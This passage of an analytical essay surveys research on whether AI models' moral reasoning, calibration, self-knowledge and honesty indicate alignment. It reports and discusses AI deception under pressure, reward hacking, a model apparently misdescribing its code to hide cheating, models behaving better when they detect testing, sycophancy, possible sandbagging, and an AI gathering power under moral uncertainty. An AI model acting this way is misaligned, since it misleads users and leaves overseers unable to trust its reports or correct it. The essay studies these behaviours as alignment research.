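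The models may not have been persuaded by their own arguments. Yuan and colleagues showed Gemini 3 Flash the reasoning of another model, Gemma 27B, without the final recommendation, and asked it to predict that recommendation. Gemini was right about 97% of the time when the recommendation was honest and 53% when it was deceptive. Half the samples were honest and half deceptive, so its predictions of honesty were right only about 67% of the time, compared with about 95% for its predictions of deception. Reading a model's reasoning can therefore expose some deceptive recommendations, but reasoning that looks honest is only weak evidence that the recommendation will be honest.

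Yuan and colleagues propose that honesty is the more stable state in these models, so almost any disturbance tends to push them back to it. Rewording a dilemma, rerunning the model or adding noise to its internal activity changed deceptive answers much more often than honest ones. Some of that difference is expected. If a model favours honesty 80% of the time and a disturbance makes it choose again at the same odds, 80% of its deceptive answers will flip but only 20% of its honest ones. But choosing again at the same odds would leave the overall share of honest answers unchanged, and reasoning raised it, so this effect can't fully explain the results.

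The two studies are consistent. In the game the model had points of its own to lose, while in the dilemmas the user would lose the raise. The model had nothing to lose by recommending honesty, so a misaligned model could easily do it.

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) suspect that models have mainly learned how good moral reasoning sounds, which they call "moral ventriloquism". They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife. AI judges then sorted the answers into Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the answers, compared with about 20% for typical adults. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made no significant difference, and each model argued in much the same way about every dilemma.

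The study also reports that some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-minded reasons for choices that fitted a lower stage. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons rather than choices, and people at any stage can argue for or against stealing the drug, so this isn't good evidence of a gap between argument and action. One would also expect high-minded language from a sincere moral philosopher. But the study does show that nearly all models use such language, which is enough to make it poor evidence of alignment.

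### Teaching a model the reasons

Developers can also choose what a model reasons about. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for teaching models to reason from a written safety policy. OpenAI first had a model answer requests with the relevant policy in the prompt, and kept the answers that used the policy well. It then removed the policy from the prompts and trained the model on these prompts and the answers it had kept, so that the model had to learn the rules and how to apply them. A final round of training rewarded answers that followed the policy. The resulting model, o1, refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than GPT-4o.

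Models may reason more safely from a few simple rules with worked cases than from a long list of detailed rules. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, trained small open models on reasoning that cited one or the other, then attacked them with an automated jailbreak. Llama-3-8B's harmfulness score was 38.4 before the training, 33.9 after training on the long list and 27.5 after training on the cases. The case-trained models also remained more helpful. Jin and colleagues think long lists encourage a model to match words to rules, so it may refuse a question about how to "eliminate" jobs at a company and miss dangers that are not on the list.

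Refusing a request is only a small part of good conduct. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its choice in terms of good values, the rate fell to about 3%.

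In an even more efficient set of examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, without facing any temptation itself. This set worked as well as a set of temptation examples 28 times its size, and the model did better on a broader test of its behaviour. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, the model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%.

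This experiment is the best evidence here that moral understanding and conduct can be connected, because the model learned to give better advice and then behaved better itself. But Anthropic chose the values and trained the model on them, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would find good values by reasoning alone. Training on bad advice makes models behave worse in much the same way. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that a model could memorise the constitution without adopting its values.

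### An AI that changes its mind

If reflection can change an AI's values, it can also lead the AI away from the values its developers gave it. Philosophers disagree about whether there are objective moral truths, so a philosophically competent AI should probably be unsure too. It would then have to take seriously the possibility that some moral truth conflicts with what people want, so it couldn't be completely certain that it ought to do what they want. An AI that is better at philosophy will find this doubt harder to ignore.

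Training might make this worse. If developers reward an AI for being sure that it should serve people, it may learn to avoid any line of thought that raises doubts, and become worse at philosophy. Or it may keep its doubts and learn to hide them.

An AI whose goal is to be good or to help people flourish has to work out what that goal means. A better understanding could change its behaviour a great deal even though the goal stayed the same. So the simple reply that a rational agent protects its final goals, and that reflection therefore wouldn't change them, is much more convincing for a paperclip maximiser than for this kind of AI.

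Moral uncertainty does not clearly favour disobedience. An AI that isn't sure what is right has a reason to avoid irreversible actions and let people keep arguing. But it might also decide to gather as much power as it can now, so that it can do the right thing once it works out what that is. Developers could try to separate moral reasoning from action, with one system doing philosophy and others acting for people who have read its conclusions. This would help only if the acting systems didn't draw moral conclusions of their own.

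An AI can also depart from human values without failing. If people in 1800 had built a superintelligence and aligned it with the values of slaveholding societies, it might have permitted slavery. A superintelligence that was better at philosophy would have objected. Under the definition of alignment used here, that objection might count as aligned with the enslaved people and misaligned with the developers.

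An outsider would have trouble distinguishing an AI that had discovered a moral mistake from one that had found a clever excuse for doing what it wanted. Both would offer sophisticated arguments, and the experiments on reasoning suggest that a model may not have reached its conclusion through the arguments it gives. An AI that had discovered a real mistake could still explain its case to people before acting.

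## Calibration and self-knowledge as honesty with oneself

An AI that mistakes an excuse for a moral discovery has deceived itself, even if it deceives no one else. People admire those who admit to themselves how little they know and why they really act. Researchers can measure two parts of this kind of honesty in an AI. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so claims held with 70% confidence are true 70% of the time. Self-knowledge is the ability to describe one's own habits and internal states correctly.

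Any agent that plans needs both calibration and self-knowledge. Suppose a plan gains 10 if it works and loses 20 if it fails, so it is worth trying only if the chance of success is above two thirds. An agent that is 90% sure of a plan that works 60% of the time will go ahead and lose 2 on average, whether it is trying to deliver vaccines or rob a bank.

Humans may be a partial exception. The biologist Robert Trivers argued that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. A salesman who believes his own pitch has no nervousness to hide, and this benefit could outweigh the harm from a few bad decisions. People can also be wrong about themselves with no obvious benefit. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions classic experiments in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

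An AI might come under similar pressure to deceive itself if its developers searched its internal activity for lies, because the search would miss a model that believed its own false statements. Self-deception would then be more common in systems with something to hide, and its absence would be slight evidence of alignment. This is speculative, and for most purposes self-deception just makes an agent less capable.

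### Two ways to score confidence

The Brier score is a common measure of how good an agent's stated probabilities are. In its simplest form, it compares the agent's confidence in each answer with the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. The score splits into two parts:

calibration error = average of (accuracy at that confidence − confidence)²

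refinement = average of [accuracy at that confidence × (1 − accuracy at that confidence)]

The table shows both parts for four invented models taking a multiple-choice test. The last column is the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, the square root of the first part.

| Model | Confidence | Answers right | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
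| A | 60% on every question | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| B | 90% on half, 30% on the rest | 90% and 30% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 80% on every question | 60% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| D | 80% on every question | 95% | 0.0225 | 0.0475 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, while model D's confidence is 15 percentage points below its accuracy. But D has a much better Brier score because it gets more questions right, which shrinks the refinement term.

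The same thing happens with real models. Ren and colleagues compared two calibration measures with chat models' accuracy and found a correlation of 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for RMS calibration error. For models that classify photographs, the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%. The Brier score is still useful for comparing ways of calibrating a single model, but a company that used it to compare a new model with an old one would mostly be reporting that the new model knew more.

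RMS calibration error also fails to measure a useful kind of self-knowledge. Models A and B get the same number of questions right, but only B is less confident in the answers that are more likely to be wrong. B therefore gets a better Brier score, but both models have an RMS calibration error of zero.

Ren and colleagues propose a standard by which RMS calibration error is a good safety measure, because developers can't improve it just by building a more capable model. But we can't infer a model's aims from it. A fraudster who is 70% sure that each victim will pay, and is right seven times out of ten, is perfectly calibrated. Developers can also calibrate a model by rescaling its confidence, which can leave its choice of answer to every question unchanged and doesn't seem to improve its character.

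Ren and colleagues also found that chat models were worse calibrated than base models, with an RMS error 11.5% higher on average. Chat models have usually had some safety training, so if calibration came with good aims, we might have expected them to be better calibrated.

The weak correlation with accuracy is only limited evidence against the idea that any capable agent will be calibrated, because training produces the habits it rewards, and grading only a model's answers doesn't reward accurate confidence. Overconfidence should hurt a model's performance more when it has to decide for itself whether to check its work or abandon a plan. These results come from 2024 models answering set questions, so they don't show whether training on long tasks has improved calibration since.

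### Asking a model about its habits

In the work that led to the discovery of emergent misalignment, Jan Betley's team fine-tuned models to take risks. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking, although the training examples contained no such description.

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could give more precise descriptions. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary agents. One agent, Macbeth, was choosing between condos that differed in five ways, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers assigned each attribute a random weight from −100 to 100 to set how much Macbeth cared about it. The training data included the choices but not these weights.

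The researchers then asked the models how heavily they would weigh each feature when choosing as Macbeth. GPT-4o's answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights implied by its choices, and GPT-4o-mini's at 0.50. The original models, without this training, scored 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models weren't just guessing what most buyers want. After further training on examples of correct self-reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, even for agents that those examples didn't cover.

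Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to want a cramped condo as a spacious one. So the models could describe preferences that few people would endorse, which suggests that a model doesn't need good preferences to be able to describe its own.

Behavioral self-awareness may also require only a simple mechanism. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a very small adjustment to a model's parameters is enough to make it describe a habit it learned in training, and that the effect is specific to the subject of that training.

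In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model has information about itself that an outsider couldn't get by observing its behavior. They trained Llama 70B to predict features of its own answers, such as the second letter or whether a number would be even. They also trained GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, to predict the same features of Llama's answers. Llama's predictions were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's. But models predicted themselves poorly before this training, and even afterwards they struggled with longer outputs such as stories.

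An examiner usually wants to know something broader, such as how often a model would lie under pressure. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured nine kinds of behaviour in small and frontier models, including flattery, cheating on tasks and breaking a company's rules. They then compared several ways of predicting in which situations a model would do these things more often:

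| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's statement about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's statement about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its statement about capable AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' statements about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
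| Other models' actual behaviour | 0.53 |

A model's statements about itself predicted its behaviour no better than its statements about AI agents in general. Frontier models did not do detectably better than small ones. The only consistent effect of asking models about themselves was to make their answers more flattering. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

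These results seem to conflict with those of Plunkett and colleagues, perhaps because the tasks were very different. A model that answers as Macbeth may use its preference for high ceilings every time it considers a condo. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a rate of lying across hundreds of situations isn't represented anywhere in a model while it answers a single question, so the model can't look it up. They also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, but the training changed that behaviour, so the models partly described how they had behaved before it.

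### Planted thoughts

A model could have little knowledge of its habits and still detect what is happening inside it at a given moment. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested Claude models for this ability by adding the activity pattern for a concept, such as "dust" or "poetry", to a model's internal activity. Lindsey told the model that this might happen and asked whether it noticed anything.

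Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a planted thought and correctly named it about 20% of the time. It had to report the thought before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred it from its own words. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never reported a planted thought. Opus 4 and 4.1, both old by late-2026 standards, were the most capable models in the study and did best, but capability did not reliably predict how the others ranked.

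Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that this amounts to introspection. A model might detect that its state is unusual without detecting that anyone has tampered with it, just as someone who feels dizzy may be right that something is wrong without knowing whether they are ill or on a boat. They added a condition in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often mistook this for tampering, even when told to distinguish the two. The Claude models might have done better, but outsiders can't run the test on them.

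The dispute matters less to an examiner than the fact that Opus 4.1 failed to report and name 80% of the planted thoughts. A model that says it has no hidden motive may be sincere but have failed to notice one.

### Models that called themselves harmful

None of these experiments compared aligned models with misaligned ones, but Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff did in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (February 2026). They took three sizes of GPT-4.1 and fine-tuned one copy of each on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and another on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. Both kinds of training can cause emergent misalignment. They then tried to repair each copy by training it further on correct answers or secure code. With the three originals, this made 15 models.

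To measure harm, they gave each model 320 provocative prompts, such as a request for the most hurtful thing to say to someone. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and only the worst answer counted. They also offered the models hypothetical choices, such as whether to avoid harm or accept it to pursue a goal.

Finally, they had the models rate themselves in four ways. Three were direct: choosing between "harmless" and "harmful", giving a number, and saying how well a statement described them. In the fourth, indirect test, they told a model that harmless agents always answer in one language and harmful agents in another, then checked which language it used. The models saw no examples of their own bad behaviour in any of these tests.

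The table shows averages over the three sizes, on scales from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful):

| Models | Measured harm | Harmful choices | Self-rated harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Trained on wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| The same, after correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Trained on insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| The same, after secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

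The corrupted models behaved worse and rated themselves as more harmful. After the repair, both their self-rated harm and their measured harm fell. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between the two was 0.79.

The models' self-ratings were least reliable after the repair. The models repaired with correct trivia did slightly more harm than the unrepaired code models (0.43 against 0.39), yet they rated themselves much less harmful (0.14 against 0.36). For GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of them, measured harm fell only from 0.73 to 0.60, but its self-rating fell from 0.63 to 0.17. A developer who relied on self-ratings would have thought the repair had mostly worked.

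Some of this gap may come from the scoring, which counts only a model's worst answer. A model that gives one terrible answer in ten scores as very harmful, but it could fairly describe itself as mostly harmless. The self-ratings also depended on the format, and the trivia models rated themselves as more harmful when choosing between two words than when giving a number.

The experiment nevertheless shows that a model can become misaligned and still describe itself fairly accurately. The convergence argument predicts this, since an agent with bad goals also benefits from knowing what it is like. Accurate self-knowledge is therefore poor evidence of alignment. The content of the model's self-reports can still be good evidence about its alignment, because a model that accurately calls itself harmful has revealed that it is misaligned.

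### When the villain thinks it is the hero

Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that their models may not have examined themselves. If fine-tuning makes a model play a villain, the model may call itself harmful because that is what a villain would say. The self-rating would then be another effect of the change in character, and a model could show the other effects without it.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found such models two months later. They fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad examples, showed each version descriptions of an aligned AI and a misaligned one, and asked which it resembled. The versions trained on bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports chose the misaligned AI in at least 96% of runs. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad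 legal advice chose the aligned AI every time, yet for 65%, 97% and 92% of questions respectively, at least one of their ten answers was harmful. A similar but weaker split appeared in Llama 3.1 70B.

In another test, each version was shown one of its own answers beside an invented answer of the opposite kind and asked which it would be more likely to give. Guessing would give 50%. The insecure-code version picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was harmful. The finance version picked its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was very harmful, and did no better than chance when it was harmless. Both versions seem to have picked the answer that fit their self-image, with little sign that they recognised their own answers.

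A model's claim to be aligned is therefore weak evidence that it is. Suppose every aligned model calls itself aligned, and half of misaligned models do too, as three of these six did. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so the claim raises a 50% probability of alignment to 67%. If 90% of misaligned models call themselves aligned, perhaps because some expect a confession to lead to retraining, the probability rises only to 53%.

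A model's confession that it is misaligned is much stronger evidence than a denial. Suppose 2% of aligned models wrongly call themselves misaligned. If half of misaligned models confess, a confession lowers a 50% probability of alignment to about 4%. If only a tenth of them confess, it still lowers the probability to about 17%. These rates are invented, except for the confession rate of one half, which is approximate. But they illustrate why asking a model whether it is misaligned can be useful even if most misaligned models would deny it.

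Better self-knowledge could make such answers more accurate, but it would also help a model trying to mislead its examiners. Lindsey points out that introspection might support more advanced deception, and *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* suggests that a model could use it to underperform on tests. A model that can predict exactly when it would cheat can warn its developers, or it can avoid those situations while they are watching. Training a model to understand itself, as Plunkett and colleagues did, therefore helps developers only if the model also honestly reports what it finds.

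## Honesty toward others

Honesty matters in all of a model's statements to people, including those about itself. Unlike curiosity or careful planning, honesty can interfere with a misaligned system's goals, so it is more likely to indicate alignment.

### Mistakes, lies and misleading truths

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, distinguish three properties of an AI system, where S is any statement:

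truthful: if the system states S, then S is true

honest: if the system states S, then it believes S

undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true

A system that is both honest and undeluded is also truthful. Suppose a hiker asks a model whether a mushroom is safe to eat, and the mushroom is in fact poisonous:

| What the model believes | What it answers | Truthful? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
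| Poisonous | "Poisonous" | Yes | Yes |
| Safe | "Safe" | No | Yes |
| Poisonous | "Safe" | No | No |
| Safe | "Poisonous" | Yes | No |

If a model sincerely tells a hiker that a poisonous mushroom is safe, the error may get the hiker killed, but the statement is honest. The model would be dishonest if it thought the mushroom was safe and called it poisonous, perhaps to save it for somebody else, even though that statement happens to be true.

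A true statement can also mislead. A programming agent that skipped the tests it expected to fail might report that every test it ran passed. The report is true and the agent believes it, so the report counts as truthful and honest under these definitions. Evans and colleagues call a system "broadly truthful" only if it also avoids misleading people in this way. They suggest asking a system whether a trusted third party would judge its earlier statement misleading, but this works only if the system answers that question truthfully.

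Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as a public standard, because an evaluator can check a statement against the world without working out what a system believes. They also worry that an honesty rule would have a loophole they call "strategic delusion". If developers reward a company's chatbot for saying that a drug has no side effects, and punish it for lying, it can satisfy both incentives by coming to believe that the drug has none.

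Honesty is more useful for judging a system's aims, though, because a lie about mushrooms shows how the model is willing to treat the hiker, while a mistake shows only that it lacks knowledge.

### Why a quiz can't catch a liar

TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) measures truthfulness with 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a popular misconception, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. The best model in the original study was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models generally did worst, probably because they had learned more of the misconceptions in human writing. Later models reversed that trend, and scores now rise with general ability.

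The benchmark compares a model's answers with the truth but doesn't measure what the model believes. If a model says that a broken mirror brings bad luck, an examiner can't tell whether it believes this or is lying. Correct answers don't show honesty either, because a dishonest model has no reason to lie about mirrors and could get a perfect score if it knew enough.

Developers have nevertheless reported such scores as evidence of honesty. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) criticize this in *The MASK Benchmark*, citing a 2023 Anthropic report that defined its honesty tests as checking whether models provide "accurate and factual information".

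### Asking twice

Ren and colleagues designed MASK to separate lies from mistakes. Each example concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.) The test has four steps:

1. **Find the belief.** The researchers ask the model a neutral question about the proposition three times. If the answer is yes or no, they also ask two indirect questions. If the model's answers conflict, they record that it has no belief.
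2. **Apply pressure.** A separate prompt gives the model a reason to say something false. It might ask for a press statement on behalf of a client whom the true figure would embarrass.
3. **Interpret the replies.** An AI judge works out what each reply claims about the proposition. It treats vague remarks such as "some people say" as evasion.
4. **Compare.** A program compares the model's statement under pressure with its belief. If they differ, the model has lied. The program also compares the belief with the truth, which gives a separate score for accuracy.

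A model that thinks the poverty rate was 3%, and says so under pressure, is inaccurate but honest. The honesty score is 100% minus the percentage of examples on which the model lies. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time.

MASK has 1,500 examples. The researchers published 1,000 and withheld 500 in case developers trained their models on the public ones. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the six kinds of pressure in MASK. For example, some prompts ask a model to invent statistics or produce disinformation, while others ask it to continue a draft that contains falsehoods or stand by a falsehood it has already told.

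Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among ten prominent ones, xAI's Grok 2 lied most often, on 63.0% of the examples. GPT-4o lied on 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%, the lowest rate of the ten. But no prominent model was openly honest on more than 46% of the examples, because models often evaded the question. Evasion doesn't count as lying, so a model that refused every request pressuring it to lie would score 100% for honesty.

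Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty, so models trained with more compute were generally more accurate but not more honest.

Part of the negative correlation between scale and honesty may come from how the score is calculated. MASK can't detect lies about propositions on which a model has no consistent belief, and small models have fewer consistent beliefs. Suppose a small model has beliefs about 40% of the propositions and lies about half of those, while a large one has beliefs about 90% and lies about a third of those. The large model lies less often when it has a belief, but its overall lying rate is higher, at 30% versus 20%. Other versions of the honesty score gave slightly weaker negative correlations. The researchers conclude only that scale by itself doesn't improve honesty.

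### Higher scores in 2026

Some newer models do much better. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b an honesty score of 88.3%, while the other models it tested, including Code World Model, scored around 45%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists scores of 95.4% for that model, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

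Ren and colleagues had already attributed differences between models mainly to developers' choices and fine-tuning, and the wide gap between gpt-oss-120b and its rivals fits that explanation. Progress hasn't been steady, though. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It was more likely to assert something it knew to be false when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) told it to.

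A model that scores high on MASK may still deceive in other ways. *Lies We Can See* (2026) tested 12 models in a social game in which an impostor must deceive the other players. It found no significant relationship between a model's MASK score and how often it won as the impostor. With only 12 models, a correlation would have to be about 0.6 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Winning also depends on skill, and a model that is honest with its users might reasonably bluff in a game.

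MASK also doesn't cover statements that are true but misleading, such as the programming agent's report about its tests. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a newer collection, Liar's Bench, whose six scenarios include leaving out important facts and evading a question with irrelevant truths.

### When a lie would pay

A misaligned agent will often be honest because, like Kant's shopkeeper, it benefits from a good reputation. Suppose it gains b from a lie that nobody notices and loses L if somebody does notice, and the chance of that is p. If it cares only about the results, it will lie when:

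(1 − p) × b > p × L

If b is 10 and L is 190, the agent will lie only when it thinks the chance of getting caught is below 5%. It could answer thousands of ordinary questions honestly because people can check the answers.

An examiner learns most about a system's alignment from cases in which a lie would benefit the system and probably go unnoticed. Suppose 95% of aligned systems and 30% of misaligned ones would tell the truth in such a case. Telling the truth would then favor alignment by a likelihood ratio of about 3.2. For a question that anyone can look up, the figures might be 99% and 97%, a ratio of only 1.02. These rates are invented, but honesty should be stronger evidence of alignment in the first case.

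Few MASK examples seem informative about alignment. The prompts usually ask a model to lie for a user or an employer, and a misaligned model can refuse to write a misleading press release without giving up anything it wants. A low score is still a bad sign in a model that talks to the public, but it may mean that the model is too obedient rather than that it has hidden aims.

Some evidence suggests that the score reflects a model's wider values. Ren and colleagues calculated how much each model preferred ten honest outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet, to ten dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. Models with a stronger preference for the honest outcomes lied less on MASK, with a correlation of −51.9% across all examples. Fine-tuning on bad examples also made models more deceptive, while fine-tuning on good examples didn't. Honesty therefore separates aligned models from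 crudely misaligned ones, although these misaligned models weren't trying to seem honest.

To catch a more careful liar, an examiner needs a test in which the model expects to get away with lying but the examiner can detect the lie. Evans and colleagues point out that a conversational AI could lie to people who know little about a subject while telling experts the truth. An examiner could therefore pose as a beginner and ask about a subject they know well.

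An informal test of Claude Fable 5.2 shows how easily people can miss a useful lie. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes giving the model programming tasks that it could complete by cheating. It seemed to cheat on only about 10% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the next best model, and what it said about its solutions made even those attempts look like mistakes by the automated grader. When peralice looked more closely, she found that the model had misdescribed its own code. The numbers it claimed to use were only slightly different from the real ones, but the differences were large enough to change what the solutions did.

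peralice calls this lying, but stresses that the work took only a couple of days and is very tentative. The model could also have made a careless mistake. Nobody can tell which without evidence that it knew which numbers it had used.

When peralice added a sentence to one of the tasks saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Tests of honesty are also less informative for a model that behaves better when it knows it is being tested.

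cheema (2026) raises the same problem in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, during its behavioural tests. In 43% of the transcripts, the evidence linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. This doesn't mean that 43% of its good behaviour was fake, since awareness could have changed a choice in either direction. cheema's complaint is that Anthropic says little about which direction it was, or how large the effect was.

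### Flattery

The most common failure of honesty in a chatbot is sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. A model can be sycophantic without a plan or a hidden goal, because people tend to prefer answers that flatter them, and a developer who trains a model on those preferences may teach it to flatter.

In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT made the chatbot extremely flattering. It also encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced users' negative emotions. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* points out that OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem, which was discovered only when users reported it.

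The method behind MASK can show whether flattery is dishonest. Suppose a model calls a poem weak when it thinks a stranger wrote it, but brilliant when it thinks the user did. It has probably said something it doesn't believe. If the user's enthusiasm really changed the model's opinion, the model is mistaken rather than dishonest, though the user gets the same bad advice.

Recent figures suggest that sycophancy is still common. For instance, models that can choose their tasks tend to avoid questions with unwelcome answers. Anthropic measures something similar by testing whether a model will correct a user who takes something false for granted. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Mythos Preview did so 80.0% of the time, Opus 4.6 76.0% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 56.7%. Some of the failures may have come from ignorance, since a model has to recognise a mistake before it can correct it.

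In June 2026, Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" on sycophancy compared with Sonnet 4.6, but also mentioned "wet blanket" replies, which err in the opposite direction. A model can flatter less without becoming more honest, because a poet learns as little from a model that criticises every poem as from one that praises them all.

Sycophancy is itself a failure of alignment, because people who ask for an opinion usually want an honest one. But its absence is weak evidence about a model's deeper goals, since a model aiming to take over a power grid could criticise a poem honestly without hindering that aim.

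### Does a language model have beliefs to contradict?

If language models have no beliefs, they can't lie in the usual sense. Ren and colleagues mostly avoid the dispute over whether models have beliefs by treating a belief as an answer that stays consistent across related questions when nobody is applying pressure. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will name Paris when asked, and will direct a traveller there when asked the way to the capital. Larger models passed these consistency checks more often.

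The researchers also asked GPT-4o, without the pressure to lie, whether it had lied in its earlier replies. Its answer matched MASK's classification in 83.6% of cases. So models do seem to have something stable that they can contradict, whether or not "belief" is the best word for it.

Evans and colleagues define lying without referring to beliefs. On their account, an AI lies when it makes a false statement that was strongly selected to benefit the speaker, with little or no selection for truth. If a company trained a chatbot only to maximise sales, its false claims about the products could be lies even if the chatbot had no beliefs.

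A more serious problem for MASK is that a model's answer to the neutral question could itself be a lie. If a model always falsely denied having some dangerous ability, MASK would record the denial as its belief and then score the model as honest for repeating it under pressure. The method therefore detects only lies that a model tells under pressure but not in response to the neutral question.

### Acting a part

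An actor who plays a liar isn't lying to the audience, and a model told to act as a company's spokesperson may also be playing a role rather than lying. Ren and colleagues therefore left out obvious fiction and silly requests, such as asking a model to say that the Moon is made of cheese, and chose prompts whose results somebody could use to deceive people. But they assumed from the situation that the model intended to mislead, and didn't measure whether it did.

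Counting such replies as lies makes sense when the concern is their effect on the public, because someone who reads a false press statement hasn't agreed to watch a performance. But the replies are weaker evidence about what the model would do for its own purposes.

Inside a model, lying on request and writing fiction may also be closely related. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) describes an experiment that deleted small sets of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The researchers used different kinds of example to choose which weights to delete, then measured how often the model lied:

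| Examples used to choose the weights | Change in Llama-3.1-8B's lying rate | Average change across five models |
|---|---|---|
| Orders to lie | −26.7 points | −13.5 points |
| Falsehoods in fiction | −51.9 points | −22.2 points |
| Falsehoods presented as mistakes | −39.6 points | −18.3 points |
| Truthful paraphrases | −1.8 points | +0.1 points |

Llama's lying rate was 60.9% before any deletions. Deleting the weights associated with fiction reduced lying more than deleting those associated with orders to lie. That would be surprising if the model used entirely separate mechanisms for fiction and lying.

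### Honesty without good aims

The same experiment shows that developers can make a model more honest without improving its aims. In another test, the unedited Llama model made false claims 68.4% of the time when instructed to lie. The edit reduced that rate to 8.3% and raised the share of correct answers from 32% to 92%. Telling the model to be honest reduced the rate of false claims only to 55.7%.

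Developers can also steer a model toward honesty by changing its internal activity while it writes. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that three ways of doing this raised Llama-3.3-70B's MASK score from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The improvement was smaller when the pressure to lie took some forms not covered by the examples used in development, such as requests for false statistics.

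Training a model specifically to be honest makes its honesty weaker evidence that the rest of its character is good, but such training could still be very useful. A misaligned model that couldn't lie would have to admit its aims when asked or refuse to answer, and either response would be a warning. Neither experiment shows that a model with hidden aims would confess to them after such an edit, because the edits reduced lies that someone else had requested, and a model may lie on its own initiative in a different way.

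### Looking for beliefs inside the model

A model that tells a consistent lie might still reveal its beliefs in its internal activity. The simplest tool for finding them is a probe, a small program that learns to recognise a pattern in that activity. In *Models know when they're reward hacking*, the interpretability company Goodfire (2026) reports that models show a clear internal signal when they cheat on tasks to get a reward, and that its probes can detect the signal as it happens. A signal like this could help show whether Fable 5.2 knew it was misdescribing its code.

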